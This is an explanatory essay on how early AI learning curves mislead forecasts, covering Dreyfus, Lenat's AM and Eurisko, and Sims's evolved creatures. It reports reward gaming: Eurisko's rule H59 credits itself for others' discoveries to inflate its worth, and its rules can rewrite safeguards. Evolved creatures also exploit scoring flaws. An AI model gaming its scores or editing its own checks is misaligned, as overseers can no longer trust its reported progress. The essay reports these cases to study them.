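# Extrapolating early learning curves from AI demonstrations, and how often it misleads

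## What a learning curve shows, and what extrapolating it assumes

A learning curve is a graph of performance against a resource that a learner uses, such as training time, data, generations of simulated evolution or hours of work. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 described how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. By 1958 Frank Rosenblatt was using the term for the perceptron, an early artificial neural network.

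In artificial intelligence (AI), people also use learning curves to make forecasts. When a system goes from useless to competent within hours, or within a few versions, observers infer that it will keep improving to a far higher level. This inference is an extrapolation, which predicts values beyond the observed range by continuing a curve, whether fitted by calculation or only imagined. Sometimes the improvement does continue, and sometimes it reaches a plateau, where more of the resource brings little or no measured gain.

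Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A year later Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had their own chess program, not yet fully debugged. They predicted that simulating creative thought would take "only moderate extrapolation" from what existing programs could do. In October 1960 the program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a philosopher's attack on the optimism of the time, reports these events.

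### One run or many versions

Two different graphs go by the name of learning curve. A within-run curve follows one system during a single training run or a single attempt at a task. An across-version curve follows a succession of systems, so it includes the work and the computing power that developers added between one system and the next. (Viering and Loog draw a finer line. They keep "learning curve" for performance on unseen data against the size of the training set, and call the graph of progress during training a "training curve".)

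Demonstrations often mix a program's own learning with its developers' improvements. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from play, but Samuel also kept revising it, and it beat a former Connecticut champion after several of these revisions. Attributing all of its progress to learning would wrongly include the gains from Samuel's work.

Extrapolating a within-run curve assumes that the same system will keep turning more of the same resource into better performance, while extrapolating an across-version curve assumes that people will keep finding improvements and paying for them. Either assumption can hold when the other fails. One system's performance may level off while later versions keep improving, and rapid improvement across versions isn't evidence that any one version improves by itself.

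Some of the smoothest curves in modern machine learning are across-version curves, although they do not look like it. Viering and Loog report that Kaplan and colleagues found a regular fall in error when they increased model size and training time along with the data, and that the pattern disappeared if either was too small. Hestness and colleagues likewise had to retune and resize their networks for each quantity of data. The error of a single network of fixed size would eventually have departed from the trend.

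An early lead is also a poor predictor of which method ends up ahead. Perlich and colleagues compared logistic regression and decision trees on 36 datasets, and the learning curves crossed in 15 of them. Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better on small samples, and decision trees did better on large ones.

### Four shapes and one worked example

Four formulas describe most of the ways people extend a learning curve. In them, y₀ is the starting score, L is the ceiling (the highest value the score or the method can reach), t is time, and n is the amount of data or some other resource.

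| Shape | Formula | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | y = y₀·e^(rt) | Doubles at a fixed interval, without limit |
| Logistic curve | y = L / (1 + ((L − y₀)/y₀)·e^(−rt)) | Looks exponential at first, is steepest at half of L, then levels off at L |
| Saturating exponential | y = L − (L − y₀)·e^(−kt) | Is steepest at the start; closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in each interval |
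| Power law (for an error) | error = a·n^(−b) + c | Keeps falling towards c, but each further gain costs a multiple of the resource |

Under the power law, error can keep falling as data is added, but how much data each improvement takes depends heavily on the exponent b. Hestness and colleagues measured values of b between 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition. If c is zero, halving the error takes about seven times as much data when b is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much when b is 0.07.

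Suppose a system scores 2 at t = 0 on a measure whose maximum nobody knows. One observer expects exponential growth, 2e^(0.5t), while another expects a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, given by 100/(1 + 49e^(−0.5t)).

| t | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 40.2 | 29.1 |
| 10 | 297 | 75 |

At t = 2 the two curves differ by about 3%, which few tests of performance could detect. At t = 10 they differ by a factor of four. Dividing the exponential formula by the logistic one shows that the proportional gap between them equals the exponential's rise so far divided by the ceiling. An observer whose measurements are accurate to within 10% therefore cannot detect the ceiling until the score has covered roughly a tenth of the way to it. For the same reason, early data give very little information about how high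 the ceiling is. A logistic curve with the same start and rate but a ceiling of 1,000 is at 5.4 at t = 2 and at 229 at t = 10.

In practice the observer is worse off, because the growth rate is unknown too. An exponential with a rate of 0.483 instead of 0.5 matches the logistic at t = 0 and t = 2, and differs from it by less than 0.5% at t = 1. At t = 10 the exponential gives about 251.

Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. Suppose an error follows the power law 100/√n, so that it is 100, 71 and 58 at n = 1, 2 and 3. A saturating curve with a floor of about 47 fits those three points exactly. The two curves still nearly agree at n = 4, where the power law gives 50 and the saturating curve gives 52. At n = 100 the real error is 10, far below the plateau of 47 that the saturating curve predicts.

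Experiments have not identified one correct shape for learning curves. In one study that Viering and Loog review, Frey and Fisher found that a power law fitted decision trees best on 12 of 14 datasets. In a later study in the same review, also of decision trees but on 121 datasets, a saturating exponential fitted best in 64 cases and a power law in 13. The two studies tried different formulas, and the second measured only the fit to points already observed, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Still, Viering and Loog conclude that no universal model exists, and they also cite cases in which performance gets worse with more data. Choosing a shape therefore requires some knowledge of what drives the improvement and what could stop it, as well as the early points.

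### What the axes do to the picture

A score in percent must eventually flatten, because it can't exceed 100. Viering and Loog use this limit to argue against a claim by Sun and colleagues that the accuracy of an image-recognition system rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. A logarithm has no upper limit, so the formula must eventually fail, however well it has fit so far. The limit on scores also means that a flat line near 100% may show that the system has stopped improving, or only that it already answers almost every test question correctly.

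Elo-type ratings, which chess federations use, have no such built-in maximum. They measure a player by results against other rated players. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the first player's expected share of the game points is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 rating points in every period, its expected score against that opponent goes 50%, 76%, 91%, 97%, 99%. The rating rises in a straight line while the percentage follows the upper half of a logistic curve, but both graphs describe the same games and neither is more correct. The rating keeps registering progress after the old opponent has become too weak to be a useful test, but it doesn't measure ability at tasks outside the game, and perfect play would still set a limit in a finite game.

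The horizontal axis matters as much. On a logarithmic time axis, each equal step to the right multiplies the time by a constant. A system that gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in training therefore appears as a straight line, even though, starting from hour 1, the first 10 points take 9 hours, the next 10 take 90, and the next 10 take 900. Viering and Loog recommend logarithmic axes because a linear axis can mask small but real gains, and because power laws and exponentials become straight lines on suitable scales, which makes departures easy to spot. But a reader may mistake the straight line for steady progress in calendar time. On a linear axis the same data look like a plateau, and a reader may dismiss the system even when a tenfold increase in computing power is cheap and on its way.

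### Which curves reach the public

Published learning curves are a selected sample. Suppose that twenty teams each try a new method, that every method's true gain is 5 points per round, and that luck shifts each result up or down by about 3 points (one standard deviation). On average, the largest first-round gain among the twenty will be about 10.6 points. If only that team publishes, its graph will be accurate, but its next round will probably bring less than half that gain.

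Teams also choose which task to show and when to stop reporting. According to Dreyfus, Newell, Shaw and Simon published nothing about their chess program while it was losing its five or six recorded games. When Simon returned to the subject, he presented a program that played only endings in which the attacker gives check at every move, which leaves far fewer moves to search. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, tells a similar story about MacHack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MacHack attracted attention by winning a few tournament games, then lost every tournament game for two years and received no further publicity. Dreyfus was hostile to the field, and researchers may stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as having moved to other work. Whatever the reason, the published record then shows the early progress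 without the plateau that followed.

Selection affects forecasts as well as results, and it may make the field look more foolish than it was. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention the pace of progress towards human-level machines. He suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less motive to write about it than optimists. If so, fewer experts shared the famous failed predictions than one would assume from reading them.

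### The first step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, gave the best-known warning against extrapolating from early success. In a 1960 survey he explained why people in his field had once felt that a working system was close. They had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. In a later talk that Dreyfus quotes, he made the point more generally, saying that the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from there to doing it well. By 1982 a writer in *Fortune*, whom Muehlhauser cites, was calling the mistake the "first-step fallacy".

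Bar-Hillel argued that the goal was further off than it looked. Dreyfus thought this too generous. He argued that no one had given a reason to think the steps taken so far led to the goal at all, and that they might lead away from it. In 1965 he compared them to the first man to climb a tree, who could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. In terms of learning curves, Bar-Hillel expected further gains to take more and more effort, while Dreyfus held that the method had a ceiling below the goal, however smoothly the curve rose.

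The argument is logically sound, since early success does not guarantee the last step. But early success can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how often methods that eventually fail also start well. Suppose a new method has a 10% chance of reaching a distant goal, and 90% of the methods that would reach it pass some early test. If 30% of the methods that would fail also pass, then passing raises the chance from 10% to 25%. If 80% of them pass, the chance rises to only 11%. The fallacy is to treat either figure as if it were near 100%. It is also a mistake to dismiss an early success as evidence, unless methods that fail pass the test as often as methods that work.

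Dreyfus's historical argument is, in effect, that dead ends nearly always start well. He surveyed game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition, and reported that each had dramatic early success followed by sudden difficulty. His own evidence is less uniform. In 1965 he conceded that there had been no simple early successes in pattern recognition. In theorem proving, the difficulty was specific to one approach. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, which searched by rules of thumb, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic logic text. A program by Hao Wang that did not use such rules then proved all 52 in under five minutes. Four areas over about a decade, with overlapping researchers and machines, are in any case a small reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate the odds for a new one).

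The tree analogy is persuasive because everyone already knows that trees end. Someone who didn't know this would be right to find each gain in height mildly encouraging. Dreyfus understood that he needed to show a similar limit for computers, and he spent most of his argument trying to do so. In chess, he pointed out, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially, so a program has to discard most of them unexamined. People manage, he argued, because they notice promising areas of the board without listing alternatives, tell essential features from inessential ones, and tolerate ambiguity until they need to resolve it. He held that no program working step by step on discrete, unambiguous data could do these things.

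### How Dreyfus's own predictions fared

The criticisms held up well over the next ten years. By 1967, Simon's deadline, no computer had become chess champion or proved an important new theorem. A 1966 report from the US National Academy of Sciences found no useful machine translation and no immediate prospect of any. In 1967 Newell himself retired the General Problem Solver, a program meant to apply one method to many kinds of problem. Half a century later, Muehlhauser judged that the 1965 report's criticisms of the methods of the time were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

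When Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, he was describing the programs of the time, so the statement was not a failed prediction. AI researchers celebrated MacHack's 1967 win against him as a refutation. Dreyfus answered that he had made no claim about the future, and the wording of his statement supports him. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, also records that the program scored one draw and four losses in an early tournament and received a provisional rating of 1239, the level of a weak club player.

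Dreyfus's longer-run predictions failed. When MacHack stopped improving, he wrote that it seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. He called further significant progress in AI extremely unlikely and said that the boundary was near. In a table of intelligent activities, he put chess and Go among those that programs could handle only in part, but IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. For another group, which included riddles, translating natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns, his entry under "kinds of program" was "None". Digital computers now do everything in that group. According to Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he also argued that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move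 fast enough for ping-pong, a game that robots have since played against people.

Dreyfus can be read more charitably. Muehlhauser notes that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the 1960s, and Dreyfus limited one conclusion of his 1972 book to "presently conceivable techniques". He also granted there that a digital program could simulate a network of neurons, and that such a program would be nothing like the rule-following ones he was attacking. Today's systems largely came from that approach. But the charitable reading doesn't account for his 1965 claim that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines with the computers of the day, or for his long-run hopes for "nondigital automata". He had good evidence that one family of methods had stopped improving, but he wrongly concluded that the machines running those methods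 could do no better.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described this kind of error in 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Shannon wrote that people extrapolate along a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so their predictions are usually too conservative. They also reason from past trends, so they predict faster trains and dismiss the aeroplane as fanciful.

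## AM and Eurisko: discovery programs that ran out of discoveries

AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford University, rediscovered parts of arithmetic in the mid-1970s. Dreyfus was an outsider who judged that other people's programs had stopped improving, but the main evidence for AM's plateau comes from Lenat himself. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes quick early progress and then a decline within the same runs. Lenat then spent six years on Eurisko, a successor designed to remove what he took to be the cause of the decline.

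### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat built AM to develop new concepts worth studying, not to solve a set problem. He gave it 115 starting concepts, most of them from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, but nothing about numbers or proof. AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots for items such as a definition, examples, generalisations and a numerical rating of its worth. Most slots started empty. About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, determined which slot to fill next, how to fill it, when to define a new concept and how to rate the result.

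The heuristics posted tasks to an agenda, a list on which each task carried reasons and a priority computed from them. AM took the task with the highest priority, worked on it for up to about half a minute of computing time, posted any new tasks that came up, and went back to the list. A typical run covered about 200 tasks in two hours. The path to prime numbers went roughly like this:

1. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. A heuristic advised loosening any test that almost nothing passes, so the program produced a weaker version of equality, which held for any two collections of the same length.
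2. An operation called CANONIZE took the strict test and the weak one and looked for a standard form f, such that x and y pass the weak test exactly when f(x) and f(y) pass the strict one. Replacing every element with the same symbol, T, does this. Any collection of three things becomes (T T T). Lenat named these strings of Ts "Numbers".
3. Restricting the set operations to strings of Ts gave arithmetic. Joining two collections became addition, and multiplication turned up in four different ways, which raised its worth.
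4. Another heuristic recommended inverting interesting operations. Inverting multiplication gives the factors of a number.
5. A further heuristic, which Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, sets out, recommends studying the inputs for which a function gives extreme results. Applied to the divisors of a number, it picks out the numbers with no divisors, one, two or three. The first two groups are nearly empty, the last turns out to contain only perfect squares, and the numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes.

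AM then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). Mathematicians had long been familiar with both ideas. The program also looked at the opposite extreme from primes, numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat thought this was a waste of time until it led to a regularity he had not known about. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915.

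### The fall in the hit rate

The best-known figures for AM's decline come from *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson 1984), a journalist's article based on interviews with Lenat. After about 200 discoveries, AM's "hit rate", Lenat's term for the share of new concepts that were any good, dropped from 62.5% to less than 10%. The program had started to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

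This within-run learning curve has only two points, and the first is less exact than it looks. In his thesis, Lenat estimated that AM had produced about 25 "winning" concepts and 100 "acceptable" ones, out of roughly 200. Those round numbers give exactly 62.5%, so the figure probably comes from them. Lenat was the only judge, and a concept was acceptable if one could defend having explored it at all. Counting only the winners, the early hit rate was about 12%.

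The decline itself is better supported, because the thesis also says that AM's performance degraded more and more as it moved away from its initial concepts. Someone who expected the next 200 concepts to be as good as the first 200 would have predicted another 125 worth keeping. At a hit rate below 10%, there would have been fewer than 20.

AM's runs ended when it ran out of memory, at about 300 concepts, but Lenat didn't think a bigger computer would have fixed the problem. He noted that performance was already falling before the memory filled up, and he blamed a shortage of rules for making new rules. He also measured progress in levels, each a connected group of valuable concepts defined in terms of the level below. AM advanced two levels, from sets to numbers and from numbers to primes and divisibility, but didn't reach a third. It never came close to fractions, and it defined exponentiation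 but found nothing interesting about it and moved on.

### What people expected of AM

There is less evidence than one might expect that contemporaries extrapolated from AM's early success. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) contains the plainest statement. Ken Haase, who was building his own discovery program at MIT, recalled that AM "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", and added that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. But he was writing eleven years after AM and named nobody who had predicted one, so his recollection is better evidence that people felt optimistic than that they made specific forecasts.

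Lenat's expectations for AM in 1976 were mixed. He wrote that AM could not progress indefinitely on its own, and that adding more heuristics would not automatically make such a program superhuman. But he also asked whether the methods that had taken AM to arithmetic could take it from number systems to abstract algebra. He guessed that some heuristics or concepts were missing, "but only a few", though he noted that mathematicians disagreed a great deal about this. His intuition was that the "right" ten meta-rules, meaning rules for producing and adapting other rules, could also correct AM's difficulty in making new heuristics.

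Lenat had already seen the early curve flatten, so he was not simply extending it. He was optimistic because he thought the plateau had one main cause, which a modest amount of further work would remove. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown recalled that adding heuristics as one more subject for the program to explore had seemed straightforward, but turned out to be much more difficult than anyone had realised.

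### Three explanations of the plateau

Lenat's first explanation was that AM's heuristics suited sets but not numbers. He described heuristics as compiled hindsight, rules that people write down after learning what works in a field by working in it. Each time AM defined a new kind of object, it needed rules specific to that kind, which it could rarely produce. It therefore fell back on rules so general that they gave little guidance. When it worked on numbers, for example, it used rules that applied to any object.

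One of Lenat's experiments fits this explanation. When he added about twenty elementary concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive with them as it had been with sets, and it arrived at notions such as parallel lines and similar triangles. The new concepts were again simple ones that general rules could handle. A second experiment supports the explanation less. According to Johnson, Lenat also gave AM some new heuristics, and the hit rate rose only slightly. Perhaps they were the wrong heuristics, but the result gives little reason to think that a few missing rules were the whole problem.

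Other experiments in the thesis suggest that the starting material largely determined what AM could discover. In one, Lenat gave all 115 concepts the same initial worth. Major discoveries took about three times as long, but AM made the same ones in the same order and missed the same ones. Picking tasks at random from the top twenty on the agenda also slowed AM by a factor of about three. But removing just the concept of equality kept it from discovering numbers.

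By 1983 Lenat had a different explanation, which accounted for AM's early success as well as its decline. AM was written in LISP, a programming language closely tied to the mathematics of functions, and it stored each concept's definition as a short LISP program. To make a new concept, it altered or combined these programs and looked at what the result described. For instance, the definition of "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a valid definition of a list of lists. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* that AM was really exploring the space of small LISP programs. Because common mathematical ideas happen to be short programs in LISP, he thought it looked "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

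The same account predicts AM's decline. As AM built concepts out of other concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind changes to long programs seldom produce anything sensible. As an invented example, suppose a change makes sense only if it fits every line of the definition, and has an independent 80% chance of fitting each one. Then 64% of changes succeed in a two-line definition, 11% in a ten-line definition and about 1% in a twenty-line one. The method stays the same throughout, and the early results give no warning of the decline unless someone is tracking the length of the definitions.

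If this is right, AM's early rate of discovery partly reflected how well LISP suited elementary mathematics. Lenat came to discount even the discovery of arithmetic. AM had started with the concept of a bag, a collection that may contain the same item more than once, which is the natural way to represent the inputs of addition and multiplication. Much of the step from sets to numbers was therefore built into the program.

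Haase looked for the cause in the structure of the process. He pointed out that a program with a fixed vocabulary can form only a limited number of combinations, roughly some power of the number of starting concepts. To go further, it must combine what it has just made, so its outputs must be usable as inputs to the same procedures. He called this closing the cycle of discovery, and some of AM's heuristics did it. One applied when some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. It defined the overlap as a new concept, which could then go back into the same rule. AM reached the concept of a prime number this way, starting from the observation that some factorisations are pairs.

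CANONIZE made AM's biggest leap, from sets to numbers, and then never worked again. Haase found that it could recognise only groupings that depend on simple changes to a list, such as adding, deleting or reordering elements. Its own output was a string of identical Ts, which had no structure of that kind left to find, so CANONIZE could not build on its own results. Lenat, not AM, connected the strings with the idea of quantity by calling them numbers. A version of CANONIZE that could work on its own output might have gone on from whole numbers to fractions, or to the arithmetic of remainders.

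Haase's diagnosis is the most useful of the three to someone watching a new system, because they can check it before progress plateaus. The test is whether the step that produced the most impressive result can take that result as its next input. But Haase had not shown that feeding results back in this way was enough to avoid a plateau. He was writing a program called Cyrano to test the idea, with a better version of CANONIZE, but in 1987 he could only say what he expected it to find.

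### Eurisko and the space fleets

Lenat first attributed AM's stall to a lack of new heuristics, and he built Eurisko to address it. Eurisko treated heuristics as concepts so that it could examine, alter and combine them by the same methods it used on other concepts. Its rules were meant to keep pace with its discoveries. This is an early example of a self-improvement loop, in which a system's output changes the system that produces the next output.

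At first, altering heuristics to produce new ones failed completely. "Time after time, the results were terrible," Lenat wrote. AM's heuristics had consisted of an IF part and a THEN part, many of them more than a page of LISP code, so random alterations nearly always ruined them. Lenat replaced these two large slots with many small, specialised ones. Once the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, alterations began to produce useful heuristics. Eurisko eventually added new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. Most of the progress over the six years, however, came from Lenat's redesigns, so it belongs on an across-version curve and does not show how fast Eurisko improved itself.

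Lenat then set Eurisko to work on the mathematics in which AM had stalled. After 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200, including 11 valuable new heuristics. "Sadly", Lenat wrote, none of these was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that great mathematicians had left little to find so close to the surface, or that his way of representing mathematics was too rigid. Eurisko had been built to get past AM's plateau, but it did not do so in mathematics. Lenat also reported that it had produced more than 300 heuristics about heuristics, but that number is little evidence of progress, because generating rules is much easier than making them useful.

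Eurisko is best known for designing a fleet for the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player designs a fleet of up to 100 spaceships on a fixed budget, following about 200 pages of rules. Lenat, who had never played the game, entered 146 concepts from the rules, such as armour and energy guns, and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the new version and an old one, and tried to derive a design rule from the difference between winner and loser. By Johnson's count, it simulated about 10,000 battles, which took two to thirty minutes each.

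The winning fleet looked absurd to the other players. It had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons, while nearly everyone else brought about twenty large ships with one huge gun each. In a typical exchange of fire, Eurisko lost about 15 ships and the enemy 5, which favoured Eurisko given the fleet sizes. The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981. The organisers then changed the rules substantially and, Lenat told Johnson, published the final version only a week or so before the 1982 event. Eurisko won again, with a fleet of mostly fast ships with no armour. The organisers said they would discontinue the tournament if Eurisko entered and won a third time, and Lenat withdrew.

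The second win is the better evidence that Eurisko had learned something of general use. Many of its 1981 designs were now illegal or useless, but some of the broader heuristics carried over. One was that the right choice in fleet design is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. Even so, Eurisko had mainly found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before. Lenat said openly that little of this would apply to a real navy. He regarded the unexplored rulebook as an advantage, and concluded that automated discovery works best where few people have searched before. Anyone extrapolating from Traveller to more thoroughly studied subjects would have been starting from the most favourable case.

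Eurisko also had human help. Every morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleted heuristics that he thought invalid and rewarded those that he understood and liked. He split the credit for the 1981 win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and said that neither could have won alone. The split is only his impression, but it matters for claims about self-improvement. A loop in which a person discards the bad rules every twelve hours may stop working without that person, in which case its early progress would not predict how it would do unaided.

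Eurisko's discoveries in Traveller also dwindled. Lenat mentions in passing that in one run it gave the fleet game a separate agenda, slowly ran out of things to try, and after some days merged what was left back into its general agenda for games. It had more success designing three-dimensional computer chips, another nearly unexplored field, where a professor of electronics helped choose the level of description. That work took about ten times as many computing hours as the fleets and yielded one interesting device for every 500 or so plausible candidates.

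### When the program could change itself

Eurisko's rules could alter anything in the system, including the record of their own performance. H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly rose almost to the maximum worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not see why it was rated so highly. Whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so gained worth from other rules' discoveries. Lenat found this kind of behavior hard to prevent because the rules could also alter any safeguard he wrote. He eventually made a small part of the program that the rules could not change.

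The episode shows how a learning curve can rise without any improvement behind it. A plot of the worth of Eurisko's highest-rated heuristic over time would have shown rapid progress, with the steepest rise coming from a rule that did nothing useful. Lenat did not see the trick when he first looked at the rule, and understood it only after carefully monitoring what it did.

Another new heuristic was to delete every heuristic the machine had made, on the grounds that they were all terrible. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

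Lenat also hoped that Eurisko would rewrite its own control code, the part that chooses which task to do and which rules to apply, as some modern language-model agents do, so he stored this code in the same form as every other concept. The attempts "always resulted in bugs", which Lenat attributed to the program's limited knowledge of programming and learning. Eurisko did better with small local changes. It found that one LISP test for sameness was a stricter and faster version of another, and substituted the faster test in its own code. Most such substitutions did harm, but a few were real improvements. Lenat concluded that large programs are in a kind of unstable equilibrium, where a random change is far more likely to break something than to improve it. Eurisko's self-improvement was therefore limited to the parts that Lenat had already divided into small, well-labelled pieces.

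### Criticism, and the recovered source code

For decades outsiders had to take most of this on trust. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's thesis as their example of a wider fault in AI research, which was building large and impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear. They found AM's performance impressive but its techniques obscure. If a few hand-made tricks produced the key discoveries, AM's early progress is weak evidence of what the general method would do later.

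Lenat agreed with the moral but wished his critics had chosen somebody else's program. He conceded that the thesis was sloppy in places, and that the 243 heuristics in its appendix had been more like 150 in the code, some of them very large. But he maintained that he had described the control structure correctly, and that the complications lay inside individual rules. He said that his "hacks" were tricks for writing LISP programs and contained no hidden mathematics. He also granted that the obscure parts his critics had pointed to, where AM assembled and tested tiny LISP programs, were central to why it worked. This nearly concedes the main point, since a reader of the thesis would have credited the heuristics. Lenat and Brown's article, printed directly after the criticism in *Artificial Intelligence*, developed this idea into the argument about representation.

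Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, called AM a behavioural success but a methodological failure, because follow-up studies had not established why it succeeded and why it failed. This seems harsh on Lenat, who published more about his program's failure than most researchers do and was praised by Haase for doing so. Dietterich's complaint does hold for independent studies. Haase's partial reimplementation was one such study, but other researchers could not simply run Eurisko, because Lenat kept the code to himself and later said he had no copy.

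The code turned up in November 2023, after Lenat's death. A programmer known as White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller in SAILDART, a public archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computer. The files had been behind a password during Lenat's lifetime. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user has since run Eurisko "with almost no changes" in a revived version of its original programming environment.

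This shows that Eurisko was a real program and still works, but not how much it could do without Lenat. Getting it to run doesn't reproduce the winning fleets, the 11 mathematical heuristics or the rate at which either appeared. Someone could now, at least in principle, run Eurisko on Traveller with nobody weeding out its mistakes each morning, and compare the result with Lenat's 40%. If AM can also be made to run, someone could give it far more than the 256,000 words of memory it had in 1976 and see whether its hit rate ever recovers.

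## Evolved virtual creatures and robots after 1994

Lenat went through Eurisko's results every morning and threw out the bad ones. In 1994 Karl Sims published a system that didn't need a person to do this. It bred animated creatures in a simulated physical world and used a formula to score each one on a measure such as swimming speed. Runs began with random assemblies of blocks and within a hundred generations produced creatures that paddled, crawled and hopped.

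### How Sims bred a creature

Sims's system was an evolutionary algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. It evolved the body and the controller together, whereas other researchers had evolved controllers for bodies that people had designed.

A creature's genome was a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node specified a rigid block's dimensions, the type of joint that attached it to its parent, and how far the joint could turn. Each arrow gave the position, angle and scale at which to attach the next block. The program grew a body by starting at one node and following the arrows. An arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of similar blocks, and two arrows to the same node produced a pair of limbs, so a short genome could describe many repeated parts.

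Each node contained a second, smaller graph for the controller. Sensors for joint angle, contact or light fed into "neurons" that computed simple functions, such as a sum, a threshold or a repeating wave, and the results became forces at the joints. When the program duplicated a limb, it duplicated the limb's controller too.

The program then put the creature into a simulated world for about ten seconds. On land, the simulation included gravity, friction and collisions. For swimming, Sims turned off gravity and added water resistance. The program scored swimmers and walkers on speed and jumpers on height, and used this score, called fitness, for selection. In a typical population of 300, the top fifth survived, and the fittest had the most offspring. Offspring either had one parent or combined the genomes of two, usually with random mutations. A run of 100 generations took about three hours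 on 32 processors.

Sims also ran contests in which two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the first scored 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂). For example, distances of 1 and 3 gave scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The two scores always average 1, so a plot of them over the generations shows which side was ahead but not whether either was improving.

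### What people expected to follow

Early progress was fast and varied. Some swimmers used flippers, and others wound through the water like snakes. In the contests, some populations found a fairly successful strategy in the first 10 or 20 generations, while others took much longer even to reach the cube. The overall winner knocked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other.

Sims selected the published creatures from many separate runs, and a few came from second runs that he started with the results of earlier ones. The creatures also exploited any weakness in the scoring. Tall creatures could gain speed by falling over, so Sims let each walker collapse before its test began. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, his web page about the project, mentions outtakes that show other unexpected ways of cheating.

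Sims was hopeful but gave no dates. He suggested that evolution could produce systems too complicated for people to understand, and that evolving intelligent behaviour might be easier than designing it. He also expected that, as computers became more powerful, virtual actors would be limited more by the difficulty of designing them than by computing power. The plainest statement about faster computers came later, in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017), which mentions a suggestion that modern computing power should have vastly increased the scale and complexity of robots evolved by methods like Sims's.

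More computing power became available. Taylor and Massey report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that several researchers, including themselves, reproduced Sims's results on standard PCs. The GOLEM@Home project, listed in distributedcomputing.info's *Internet-based Distributed Computing Projects*, evolved virtual robots in a screensaver on volunteers' machines.

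### Robots evolved in simulation and then built

Sims's creatures existed only in simulation. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, also evolved machines in simulation, but then built three of them. The machines consisted of bars, ball joints, motors that changed the length of a bar, and artificial neurons that drove the motors. They had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movement but not react to their surroundings.

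Each run started from 200 empty designs. Mutations added, removed, split or resized parts, and fitness was how far a machine's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network. Usually nothing moved for several tens of generations, because movement required at least one neuron with a changing output, connected to a motor. After 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 evaluations, machines usually had around 20 building blocks. A program converted some of the winners into solid shapes. A 3D printer then made each body in one piece, including the joints, and people snapped in the motors.

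| Machine | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance on a real floor, adjusted for scale (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

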